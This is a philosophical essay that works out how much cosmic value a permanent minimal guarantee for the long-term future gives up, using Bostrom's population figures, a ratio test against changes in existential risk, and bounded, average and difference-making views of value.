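# Tiny fractions of cosmic value: how moral uncertainty and fanaticism bear on cheap guarantees for the long-term future

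## What a billionth of cosmic value is

A floor is a minimal guarantee for the long-term future that people fix in advance and intend to keep whatever else happens. One example would be a minimum share of resources for every living person. Another would be a short legal code that binds every settled star system. The code in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would let settlers live as they pleased, provided they did not take what belonged to others, destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. A permanent commitment to particular institutions would also be a floor. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for carrying liberal institutions, including property rights, through the transition to advanced AI.

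Every guarantee of this kind takes resources that could have gone elsewhere, and the rules that protect it may forbid better uses of resources. Cosmic value is the value that a civilisation from Earth could achieve with all the resources it could ever reach. A guarantee's foreclosed fraction is the share of cosmic value that it permanently puts out of reach. A foreclosed fraction of one billionth could be trivial or catastrophic, depending on one's moral view and, to a surprising degree, on how one describes the loss.

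People are proposing guarantees now because they expect advanced AI to settle a great deal in a short time. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think that the first periods of space settlement will capture essentially all the resources humanity will ever have, and could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) recommends aiming first for a viatopia, a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future even if nobody in it knows yet what such a future would look like. Its provisional ingredients include material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, on the model of John Rawls's primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. A guaranteed minimum for everyone fits that model fairly well. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is more concrete. It recommends, rather than predicts,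 a scenario in which the creation of superintelligence waits until 2040, and its closing material discusses property rights over galaxies. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the auction of galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. The same scenario is the source of the nightwatchman in Forethought's legal code, an AI that travels with every probe and stops the colony from seizing what others own.

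Some of the same people would rather make nothing permanent yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* advises delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Viatopia itself calls for keeping a wide range of futures possible, and a permanent guarantee narrows that range at least a little. The nightwatchman proposal would, by its own account, be a lock-in event, meaning a choice that later generations could not easily undo. It could close off moral progress if its code were too broad, and would leave gaps for rogue actors if the code were too thin. A more basic objection is in *on owning galaxies*, which rejects the idea that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. A floor that rests on ownership would secure nothing if those rights disappeared.

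### Twenty galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies in the affectable universe, the part that our civilisation could ever influence, at 20 billion. A billionth of that is 20 galaxies. To turn galaxies into people takes two more figures. One is the number of stars in a galaxy, for which 10¹¹ is a round assumption. The other comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ biological humans. The sums here and below combine published figures, and none of the cited authors applies them to a floor:

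20 galaxies × 10¹¹ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 2 × 10²² people at a time.

That is over two trillion times the present population of about eight billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. A billionth of it is therefore larger than the whole affectable universe as they had previously understood it.

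Bostrom's figures are for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way. He gives it 10¹³ stars, which makes the 20 galaxies about a fifth of his supercluster. His estimate that it has room for 10²³ biological humans is the one he considers conservative. His other estimate allows for simulated minds. A star with a planet-sized computer around it might supply 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain needs roughly 10¹⁷ or less, so each star could support about 10²⁵ minds at once. On those numbers the 20 galaxies hold about 2 × 10³⁷ people, a million billion times more than on the biological estimate. Bostrom says that for his purpose it matters only that the numbers are huge, not exactly what they are. The uncertainty also doesn't affect a floor set as a share of the total, because 20 galaxies out of 20 billion are one billionth whether each star supports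 ten billion people or ten trillion trillion.

The loss can also be expressed as a delay. Bostrom estimates that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point is worth delaying space colonisation by over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a very long delay uses up only a small part of that time. A billionth is ten million times smaller than a percentage point, so by the same reasoning, losing a billionth of cosmic value is about as bad as starting colonisation one year late.

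Feeding and housing people would not use up a billionth of the reachable universe. On Bostrom's figure for biological humans, ten billion people could live around a single star. The reachable universe has some 2 × 10²¹ stars on the assumptions above, so one star is about 5 × 10⁻²² of the total. A floor with f at a billionth could use 200 stars for each of ten billion beneficiaries. Most of the loss would therefore have to come from enforcement, restrictions, or waiting. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal might require holding back the probes until people have reflected enough on the rules, and a one-year delay would use up the whole billionth.

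We can't infer f from the amount of matter a floor uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources plausibly achieve far more value per unit than almost any others. Twenty galaxies that would have gone to mediocre purposes are therefore worth much less than a billionth of what was possible. Judging by matter can also make us underestimate f, which is the more serious error. One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples of a future moral catastrophe is a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or disruptive. A floor that included such a ban might use no galaxies and still rule out most of cosmic value. Saying that a floor gives up a billionth of cosmic value assumes that its drafters have avoided such bans.

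### The running example

A floor that secures a good life for about 10¹⁰ people, with f = 10⁻⁹, gives up the equivalent of 20 galaxies put to their best use. This figure for f rests on the assumption that value grows in proportion to well-used resources. On several views that reject this assumption, the same 20 galaxies have a different value.

The floor may also change the chance that the future goes well. People who know that their share is safe may have less reason to race or fight for a larger one. A code that prevents a single reckless colony from destroying everything would directly raise the chance, if it worked. But the floor could also lower it. Forethought points out that identical nightwatchmen with a common bug would expose every settled star system at once, and a badly drafted guarantee might lock in a mistake. The example therefore allows the change to be positive, negative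 or zero.

If it is zero, the floor looks bad in this comparison. Counting the population at a single time in both cases, ten billion people gain a good life and 2 × 10²² possible people never exist, which is two trillion for each person who gains.

### Value, chance and doubt

Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value by choices between gambles, rather than by simply counting people. They set the value of near-term extinction at zero. One future is then more than twice as good as another if a fifty-fifty gamble between the first future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. Likewise, a future that falls one billionth short of the best is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and the best future otherwise. Moral views that disagree about almost everything can use this definition, including many non-consequentialist ones, though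 not views that hold some outcomes to be incomparable.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people has the same expected value as saving ten people for certain.

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not has a credence in rain a little above 0.5. A person is morally uncertain when their credence is spread over several moral theories. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a person gives a third of their credence to each of three kinds of utilitarianism. Such a person might know every physical fact about a floor and still not know whether it was worth having. Comparing the theories is difficult because each has its own scale of value, and none includes a rule for converting its units into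 another's.

A view is unbounded if it sets no ceiling on value. The unbounded view that matters most here is the total view, which takes value to be the sum of welfare, so the twenty-billionth galaxy of happy people adds as much as the first. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, and further good things eventually add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people at any time, confined to our solar system. In their illustration, a bounded view gives this utopia 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future. On the unbounded total view, it would achieve about 5 × 10⁻²¹ of the possible value, assuming the star counts above and equally happy people everywhere.

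Fanaticism, as a technical term in this literature, is the view that any guaranteed good, however large, is worse than a chance of something sufficiently better, however tiny that chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a choice between a guarantee of the same society, a common-sense utopia, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is far better, because its expected population is roughly 2 × 10²⁶, against 10¹¹ for the guaranteed utopia. Most people recoil from that conclusion. But anyone who thinks that value has no ceiling, and who always ranks options by expected value, has to accept it, even in versions where the chance is far smaller.

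### A share and a count

If the reachable universe were divided equally among the eight billion people alive today, each person would get two and a half galaxies, and a billionth of the whole would be eight people's shares. Losing a billionth of any ordinary budget would be negligible. Losing a billionth of the reachable universe also means that 2 × 10²² people who might have lived will not. Both descriptions are accurate and rest on the same arithmetic, so more careful calculation will not settle which one to act on.

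Moral views differ on what the loss should be compared with. The unbounded total view compares it with other lives by number, so ten billion lives come nowhere near outweighing 2 × 10²². Bostrom argues that wasting cosmic resources is an enormous loss on any view that does not discount the future or give a life less weight because many others exist. He includes views that value noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as well as utilitarian views that value only pleasure. On a view with a low enough upper limit on total value, the other 19,999,999,980 galaxies may already have supplied nearly everything worth having.

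Yet even on the total view, this count does not settle whether to accept the floor. A floor that changes the odds of a good future affects all of cosmic value, not just 20 galaxies, so the relevant comparison is between the share given up and the change in probability. A billionth is then a very small sacrifice, if the floor improves the odds by more than that and if anyone could know it. Someone unsure which moral view is correct has a further problem. Accepting the floor means a loss of 2 × 10²² people under one theory she takes seriously but next to no loss under another, and she still has to decide whether to accept it.

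## The unbounded total view: a vast loss that can still be worth accepting

On the unbounded total view, value grows in proportion to the number of good lives. It follows both that the 2 × 10²² people missing from 20 galaxies are a vast loss and that a very slight improvement in the odds of a good future outweighs that loss.

### Why a life counts the same in a crowded universe

Bostrom calls views that share this premise aggregative. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person exists yet. He makes these assumptions for simplicity and does not try to prove them.

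The intuitive case for unbounded total views is fairly good. Suppose happy settlers in one galaxy learn of equally happy settlers in another, too far away ever to reach. The first settlers' lives haven't changed, so it would be odd if those lives now added less value to the world.

Philosophers call the formal version of this thought separability: a choice should depend only on the people whom it affects. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, violates it. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare is part of the average. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces the objection to Jeff McMahan and its Egyptian form to Derek Parfit, and observes that the simplest way to avoid all such problems is to require full separability between individuals. Four further conditions then lead to an additive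 view, one that gives each life a value and sums them:

- anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which life)
- completeness (the view can rank any two outcomes)
- Pareto (what is better for someone and worse for nobody is better)
- continuity (tiny changes in welfare never make the ranking jump)

Besides the total view, these conditions allow critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount for each life, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off. The choice among these views makes little difference to the value of a floor. If lives are equally good everywhere, and good enough to count as a gain, all three views make value proportional to the number of lives, so 20 galaxies out of 20 billion hold a billionth of the total value.

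One can reject full separability without holding that the welfare of ancient Egyptians affects what we should do now. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* accepts that some violations of separability are less embarrassing than others, and someone who values variety might think that the twenty-billionth galaxy of happy people adds less than the first. Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds as long as a significant component of the good is aggregative. Suppose half of all value came from variety, which the remaining galaxies would still supply in full, and half from the sum of welfare. Losing 20 galaxies would then remove half a billionth of all value instead of a billionth, which hardly changes the problem.

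Separability matters more when the whole future is at stake. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) argue that it is crucial to how much the long-term survival of civilisation matters relative to other aims, since average utilitarianism can rank a change that affects vastly more individuals as the smaller improvement. They add that several non-additive views come to agree with additive ones when the background population is large enough, and that the real one may be large enough. If so, someone who rejects separability may still have to reason in practice as if she accepted it.

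Value could be additive across people without being exactly proportional to resources, because a larger civilisation might gain from specialisation and trade. Forethought's *Better Futures* assumes that such gains level off at the largest scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere. It sets aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because they imply that it is worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. Even if value grew with the square of resources, losing a billionth of the resources would reduce value by only about two billionths.

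Adding up welfare ranks outcomes, but ranking gambles requires a further rule. Humanity has only one future, so it is hard to defend maximising expected value here on the familiar ground that gains and losses even out over many gambles. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, instead derive the rule of maximising expected total welfare from two weak dominance conditions, one applied to risk and one to individuals, together with other axioms. The condition on risk is roughly that an option is better if it does at least as well however the uncertainty turns out, and does better in some cases. A reader who finds the results fanatical can still reject an axiom, and later sections examine the drawbacks of doing so.

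### The ratio test

Bostrom's case for tiny changes in probability starts from a deliberately modest future. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is a change of 10⁻⁸, so the expected gain is 10⁸ lives, a hundred times a million. With digital minds his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives. Even at a 1% chance that this bound is right, a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁵⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's text gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. A reader who posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* to the Effective Altruism Forum was puzzled by it too. The slip understates his own conclusion.)

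He infers that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. He also thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. A floor that guarantees a good life to ten billion people is an ordinary good in this sense, so on the total view its effect on existential risk should matter far more than the benefit to those people.

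The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such enormous estimates are inflated, partly because of how they treat risk that accumulates over time. But we can assess a floor that gives up a share of the future without estimating the future's size. The derivation below does this with arithmetic on the running example, a calculation that none of the cited authors carries out for a floor.

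Suppose a good future has probability p and value V, and every other outcome has value zero. The floor raises p by d but rules out a fraction f of V.

Expected value without the floor: p × V

Expected value with the floor: (p + d) × (1 − f) × V

The floor is worth adopting if the second is larger. V appears in both and cancels:

(p + d)(1 − f) > p, which is the same as d > pf / (1 − f).

When f is tiny, 1 − f is nearly 1, so the condition becomes d > pf. With p = 0.5 and f = 10⁻⁹, the break-even probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one chance in two billion. This probability is the same whether a good future contains 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². Dangerous later centuries don't change it either, provided the floor doesn't affect them. If civilisation survives them with probability s, then s multiplies both sides and cancels, as V did.

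One can also run the test backwards and ask how much of the future the total view would pay for a given improvement in the odds. The largest acceptable f is d / (p + d), which for p = 0.5 gives:

| Rise in the chance of a good future (d) | Largest share worth giving up | Galaxies, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| one percentage point | about 2% | about 390 million |
| one in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 40,000 |
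| one in a billion | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 |
| one in two billion | 10⁻⁹ | 20 |
| one in a trillion | 2 × 10⁻¹² | a twenty-fifth of one galaxy |

A pessimist should be more willing than an optimist to accept a floor, because giving up the galaxies is a loss only if the future goes well. At p = 0.01, the break-even probability d falls to 10⁻¹¹. The break-even point also depends on how good the alternative to a good future is. If the alternative had 0.9 of the good future's value, a given d would add only a tenth as much value, so d would have to be ten times the original, about 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the alternative were as bad as the good future is good, half the original d would be enough.

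An Effective Altruism Forum entry on Bostrom's idea of astronomical waste, drawing on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies a similar test by comparing shares of value directly. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so one shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its usefulness per year. A decade of delay therefore wastes perhaps a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of catastrophe over that decade wastes a thousandth in expectation, a million times more. On this estimate, a floor with f at a billionth gives up as much value as ten years of delay, whereas Bostrom's figures imply that it gives up only as much as one year.

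*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the general form, which splits the expected value of any action into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future as things stand. The second is the change in the value of the future, multiplied by the new chance of avoiding catastrophe. For a floor, the two parts are dV and −(p + d)fV, and requiring their sum to be positive gives the ratio test again.

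Its main target is Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable for ever. The government is worth having under maxipok, but it fails the ratio test, because 1 × 0.95 is less than 0.99 × 1. To pass, it would have to remove a risk of more than 5%. If the same government reduced the future's value by only a billionth, it would be worth having on the total view. So on this view, whether to accept a permanent institution depends on whether the risk it removes is greater than the fraction of the future's value it gives up.

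A floor could also lower p, for instance through a common software bug. If it lowered p by one chance in two billion, the total loss would be twice the loss from the foreclosed fraction alone. It is unclear whether anyone could estimate effects this small, or even tell whether they are positive or negative.

### When only the beneficiaries gain

V no longer cancels if the floor's benefit is a fixed number of lives instead of a change in the odds. If the floor leaves p unchanged, it benefits 10¹⁰ people at an expected loss of p × 2 × 10²² = 10²² people. The loss is 10¹² times the benefit, so on the total view, the floor is not worth accepting.

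This verdict depends on the size of the future. The factor of 10¹² uses Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, and with his figures for simulated minds it becomes 10²⁷. Comparing only the people alive at one moment also makes the floor look better than it is. If the beneficiaries each lived for a century and the galaxies would have supported successive generations for a billion years, the factor would be ten million times larger.

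The total view still supports feeding people. With d at zero, the biological estimate and p at 0.5, the benefit to ten billion people justifies an f of up to 10⁻²¹, which is two stars. A single star could support all of them, so a total utilitarian would agree to that much without any promise about the odds, but she would object to using 20 galaxies.

If a floor both benefits its recipients and raises p, the recipients' welfare adds almost nothing to the total utilitarian case for it. Their welfare is worth as much as a rise in p of 5 × 10⁻²², so counting it lowers the break-even probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ by only one part in a trillion. A total utilitarian would not give up a billionth of the universe for the recipients' sake alone, though many people would defend a minimum share for everyone on those grounds. She would have to be persuaded that secure people race less, fight less, or make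 fewer irreversible mistakes.

### What the twenty galaxies would be used for

The sums so far treat the floor's galaxies as a dead loss. If the floor reserves them for its beneficiaries, they will presumably do something worthwhile with them. Let e be the efficiency of that use, meaning the value it yields divided by the value of the best use of the same resources. The net loss is then f(1 − e), and the ratio test becomes

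d > pf(1 − e).

At e = 0.9 the break-even probability falls from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. At e = 0.5 it only halves, and at e = 0.001 the correction is too small to notice. The correction applies only to resources that somebody uses. A floor that requires a year of waiting, or that bans a valuable activity everywhere, yields nothing to offset what it forecloses, so e is zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect a low e. If value adds up across space and time, some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as will fit. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Future people could use the same matter in an astronomical number of other ways, few of which are likely to come close in value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the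 value of different uses to have a fat-tailed distribution, like wealth and city sizes, with a few uses worth far more than nearly all the rest. They add that someone unsure whether the tail is fat should still expect a fat one after averaging over her uncertainty.

Their evidence from human experience is thinner. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of ecstasy, and Dostoevsky valued a few seconds of the happiness that came with his epilepsy at ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men exaggerated. In a preliminary survey they cite, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two is far less than several orders of magnitude, but human brains are all rather alike, and other kinds of mind might vary much more.

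Value might also be a product of several factors, so that a low score on one makes the total low even if the others are high. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a toy model in which each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand scores about 0.48. If the same held for a single galaxy, a use that was half as good as possible on all five factors would have an e of about 0.03.

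Bostrom's two population estimates yield a far lower number without appealing to bliss. On his figures, a star supports 10¹⁵ times as many simulated minds as biological humans. If a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one, beneficiaries who fill their galaxies with biological humans are using those galaxies at an efficiency of 10⁻¹⁵. Someone who doubts that simulated minds are conscious, or thinks they would matter less, can resist that conclusion.

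If most uses of resources are poor, the 20 galaxies would probably have gone to a poor use anyway. For a total utilitarian, though, even a small chance that they would have been used very well keeps the expected loss from the floor close to its full size, because the futures in which that happens contain most of the expected value. Suppose that a good future has a one in ten chance of using everything as well as possible and otherwise produces a thousandth as much value, and that the floor's galaxies also produce a thousandth of what they could. The floor then loses nothing in nine cases out of ten, but the tenth case contains 99% of the expected value, so the expected loss is still about 99% of a billionth.

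### A finite universe

All of this assumes that V is finite. If V were infinite, a billionth less than V would still be infinite, and the ratio test could not be applied. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the value our decisions can affect is finite unless current physics is wrong in specific ways. The universe's accelerating expansion puts everything beyond about 14.5 billion light-years permanently out of reach. They estimate that the reachable universe can store at most about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits of information, and matter as we know it will eventually decay. Any being that values something has to represent that value physically, so the values it can assign are also finite.

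They first apply the point to economic growth. If the world economy grew 2% a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years, but people could have settled at most our own galaxy by then. Since civilisation can't expand faster than light, the resources it controls can grow at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth must eventually outpace them.

Some people hold that one good is infinitely better than another, so that no number of bananas could make up for a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent this ranking. If the universe has room for at most M of any good, then giving each life a weight of M + 1 and each banana a weight of 1 ensures that a single life outweighs all the bananas that could exist. On this argument, an advocate who called a floor infinitely valuable would be claiming a very large finite weight for it, which could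 in principle go into the same calculation as everything else.

Physics limits how many galaxies a civilisation can use, but it doesn't make the last one worth less than the first, so the view is still unbounded. V is finite and cancels as before, f is still a billionth, and 2 × 10²² people are still missing. The limit also doesn't stop tiny probabilities from dominating a decision. Sandberg and Manheim suggest that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince anyone that the event had happened. But their cut-off is roughly one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, a number with more than 10¹²² digits, and one chance in two billion is far above it.

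Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that a total utilitarian might look for much more value than our universe could hold. Dai had argued earlier that such a utilitarian might act as though she had traded away influence here for influence in universes with far more resources. A billionth of this universe would then be a small part of her concerns.

Sandberg and Manheim concede that if there is any chance their argument is wrong, infinite expected value returns, along with a version of Pascal's wager in which finite stakes make no difference. One of their replies is to question risk-neutrality, the policy of valuing a gamble at exactly its expected value. People often defend that policy on the grounds that gambles can be hedged or repeated, but nobody can hedge or repeat a gamble on which physical laws are true. The same is true of a gamble on the future of humanity, so a total utilitarian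 who gives up risk-neutrality to escape the infinities needs some other reason to trust the ratio test, such as the dominance argument of Gustafsson and colleagues.

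## Bounded and person-affecting views: when the last billionth is worth almost nothing

On the total view, the twenty-billionth galaxy is worth as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia, in which bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise and animals suffer very little, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. The total view implies that the gamble is far better, which makes the view hard to believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this among the reasons for thinking that value is bounded.

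One could instead keep value proportional to resources and refuse to gamble. Forethought notes that a theory of which outcomes are better can be combined with a separate prohibition on fanatical gambles, but finds it odd to rate the gamble so highly at all. A ceiling on value prevents that high rating. If the utopia already has 0.8 of the best feasible value, the gamble is worth at most 0.00001 of that value, and the utopia is worth at least 80,000 times as much as the gamble.

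### How high the ceiling is

One function is enough to show what a ceiling does to the cost of a floor. Let R be the number of well-used galaxies, and let

U(R) = 1 − exp(−R/k).

Value starts at 0 and approaches 1. The constant k fixes how fast it gets there: k galaxies achieve 63% of the possible value, and 3k galaxies achieve 95%. Losing 20 galaxies out of R costs about (20/k) × exp(−R/k). None of the cited authors applies this function to a floor, and the sums here and below are only illustrations. With R = 2 × 10¹⁰ galaxies and an even chance of a good future, they come out as follows:

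| k, in galaxies | Value lost with 20 galaxies | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| no ceiling (total view) | 10⁻⁹ of the total | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | a decimal point followed by over eight billion zeros | effectively zero |

Lowering k by a factor of 20, from 2 × 10¹⁰ to 10⁹, makes the loss about nine million times smaller. So we learn little from hearing only that someone thinks value has a ceiling. She should judge the floor almost as a total utilitarian would if the ceiling is high, but can ignore the foreclosed fraction altogether if it is low.

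Preferring the common-sense utopia to the gamble supports a very low ceiling. At Bostrom's ten billion people per star, the utopia's population amounts to ten stars, or 10⁻¹⁰ of a galaxy. Even if k were one galaxy, the utopia would have only 10⁻¹⁰ of the possible value, and the gamble would still be a hundred thousand times better. The utopia is better only if k is below about a million stars, and it has 0.8 of the possible value only if k is about six stars. Someone who adopts a ceiling because she prefers the utopia therefore needs one so low that 20 galaxies out of 20 billion have no measurable value.

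All this assumes that people use the remaining galaxies well. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, on a bounded view, a civilisation can make up for inefficiency by using more resources, but that works only if it has resources to spare. Suppose that k is 10⁹ well-used galaxies and that a typical galaxy produces a thousandth of the value it could. The whole reachable universe is then equivalent to 2 × 10⁷ well-used galaxies, far below the ceiling, and losing 20 ordinary galaxies again removes about a billionth of the value achieved. If k were only six stars, the reachable universe would far exceed the ceiling even at a thousandth of the possible efficiency, so the loss would still matter very little.

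### The universe, or humanity's part of it

A bounded view must also specify what its ceiling applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural candidate is the value of the whole universe, which may be infinite and probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. If it does, everything humanity could ever do would change the universe's value only slightly. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so each of humanity's 20 billion galaxies would add almost the same value. Twenty galaxies would then be worth about a billionth of what humanity could contribute, and the ratio test would apply again.

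One bounded value function is x/(x + 1), where x is the number of flourishing galaxies anywhere. If humanity is alone and fills 20 billion of them, losing 20 lowers total value by only 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If there are also 10²⁰ flourishing alien galaxies, everything humanity could contribute is worth about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, and the 20 galaxies are worth about 2 × 10⁻³⁹, a billionth of that contribution.

Something similar happens on views that have no explicit ceiling but give little weight to numbers. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) uses average utilitarianism as its leading example. Suppose N people exist whatever we do, with average welfare c. If N is much larger than n, adding n people at welfare w changes the overall average by roughly n(w − c)/N, so the effect is proportional to the number of people added. Average utilitarianism thus comes to agree with a critical-level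 view whose critical level is c. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least substantially larger than the present human one, since Earth alone has held trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects at any recent time. Quintillions are still thousands of times fewer than the 2 × 10²² people whom 20 galaxies could hold at once, so for losses on the scale of a floor, the argument probably needs the background population to include aliens.

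It also depends on the shape of the curve. With the exponential function from the table, adding B alien galaxies multiplies every gain humanity can make by the same factor, exp(−B/k). This factor cancels when we compare humanity's options, as long as those options are independent of the number of aliens. With k at one galaxy, the last 20 remain a negligible part of humanity's contribution however many alien galaxies there are. A defender of low ceilings can therefore apply one to the whole universe. But because the factor shrinks so fast as B grows, if she is unsure how many aliens there are, her decisions will depend almost entirely on what would happen if the universe were nearly empty.

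The alternative is a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If k is set at a few stars, this view gives the intuitive answer about the common-sense utopia, and the existence of aliens does not make the ratio test apply again. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. It is hard to see how the dominated option could be better.

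For example, suppose aliens have filled either no galaxies or ten, with equal probability. Under a cautious plan, humanity fills nine galaxies in either case. Under a bold plan, it fills 20 if there are no aliens and none if there are. The universe ends up with nine or 19 flourishing galaxies under the cautious plan, and ten or 20 under the bold plan. The bold plan is therefore at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. But if we put a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, with k at 5, the cautious plan scores 0.83 and the bold plan 0.49, because the bold plan has an even chance of making no difference. On the same reasoning, one could favour a floor because it makes humanity's own contribution more secure, even if the universe would have better prospects without it.

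Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that preferences of this kind cannot be an expression of benevolence. In their example, a rescuer named Jon hears of a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon cares about the size of the difference he makes, he will hope it is severe. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are always morally wrong, and they discuss a defence on which making a difference gives a person's life more meaning. That defence may excuse some of Jon's feelings, but it seems a poor basis for deciding what everyone in the distant future is guaranteed.

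*Better difference-making views* suggests repairing difference-making views by sorting each option's outcomes before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which state of the world. In the alien example, we would compare 20 galaxies with 19 and ten with nine, and the bold plan would win both times. It also proposes dropping inaction as the privileged baseline. But it concedes that on most of the repaired views, the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available. It also concedes that these views might support risky bets even more strongly than plain expected value does, so they would be of little use to anyone who wanted a ceiling in order to avoid a 0.001% gamble.

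### Goods and bads

So far the lost galaxies have contained only good lives. Once suffering enters, it matters a great deal whether one subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling or afterwards. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these joint and separate aggregation. They compare ten units of good and one of bad with five units of good and no bads. Using the exponential function with k at 2 units, and treating bads as the mirror image of goods:

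| | Ten goods, one bad | Five goods, no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint: net first, then apply the ceiling | U(9) = 0.99 | U(5) = 0.92 |
| Separate: apply the ceiling to each, then subtract | U(10) − U(1) = 0.60 | U(5) = 0.92 |

The larger, slightly flawed future is better if goods and bads are aggregated jointly, but much worse if they are aggregated separately, because the value of the goods has then nearly reached its ceiling while the first unit of bad still counts almost in full.

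In an astronomically large future the gap becomes extreme. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that has settled all 10²² stars of the affectable universe (about five times the star count used above) and devotes one part in 10²² to bad purposes. The same share of a world economy with $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent, but here it is one star system of bads. If a common-sense utopia around one star is at least halfway to the ceiling on goods, and bads mirror goods, then one star system of bads is at least halfway to the limit on bads. This nearly perfect universe would therefore achieve less than half the possible value.

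On such a view, giving up the 20 galaxies loses no measurable value, whereas preventing a star system's worth of suffering could be worth half of everything. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it would justify the floor. If bads would have occurred evenly across all galaxies, leaving 20 of them empty would be a slight improvement, because it would remove a billionth of the bads and almost none of the value of the goods. The gain would be up to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

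Some floors would do much better than others by this standard. A guaranteed income for living people might prevent very little suffering elsewhere. The nightwatchman's code forbids astronomical amounts of suffering, but could allow enough cruelty on a single planet to matter here. A stricter code would prevent more cruelty but would be more likely to ban valuable things by mistake, though that mistake would lose little value given a low ceiling on goods. A more serious mistake would be a guarantee that itself caused suffering, for instance by leaving digital minds unprotected and locking in their exclusion.

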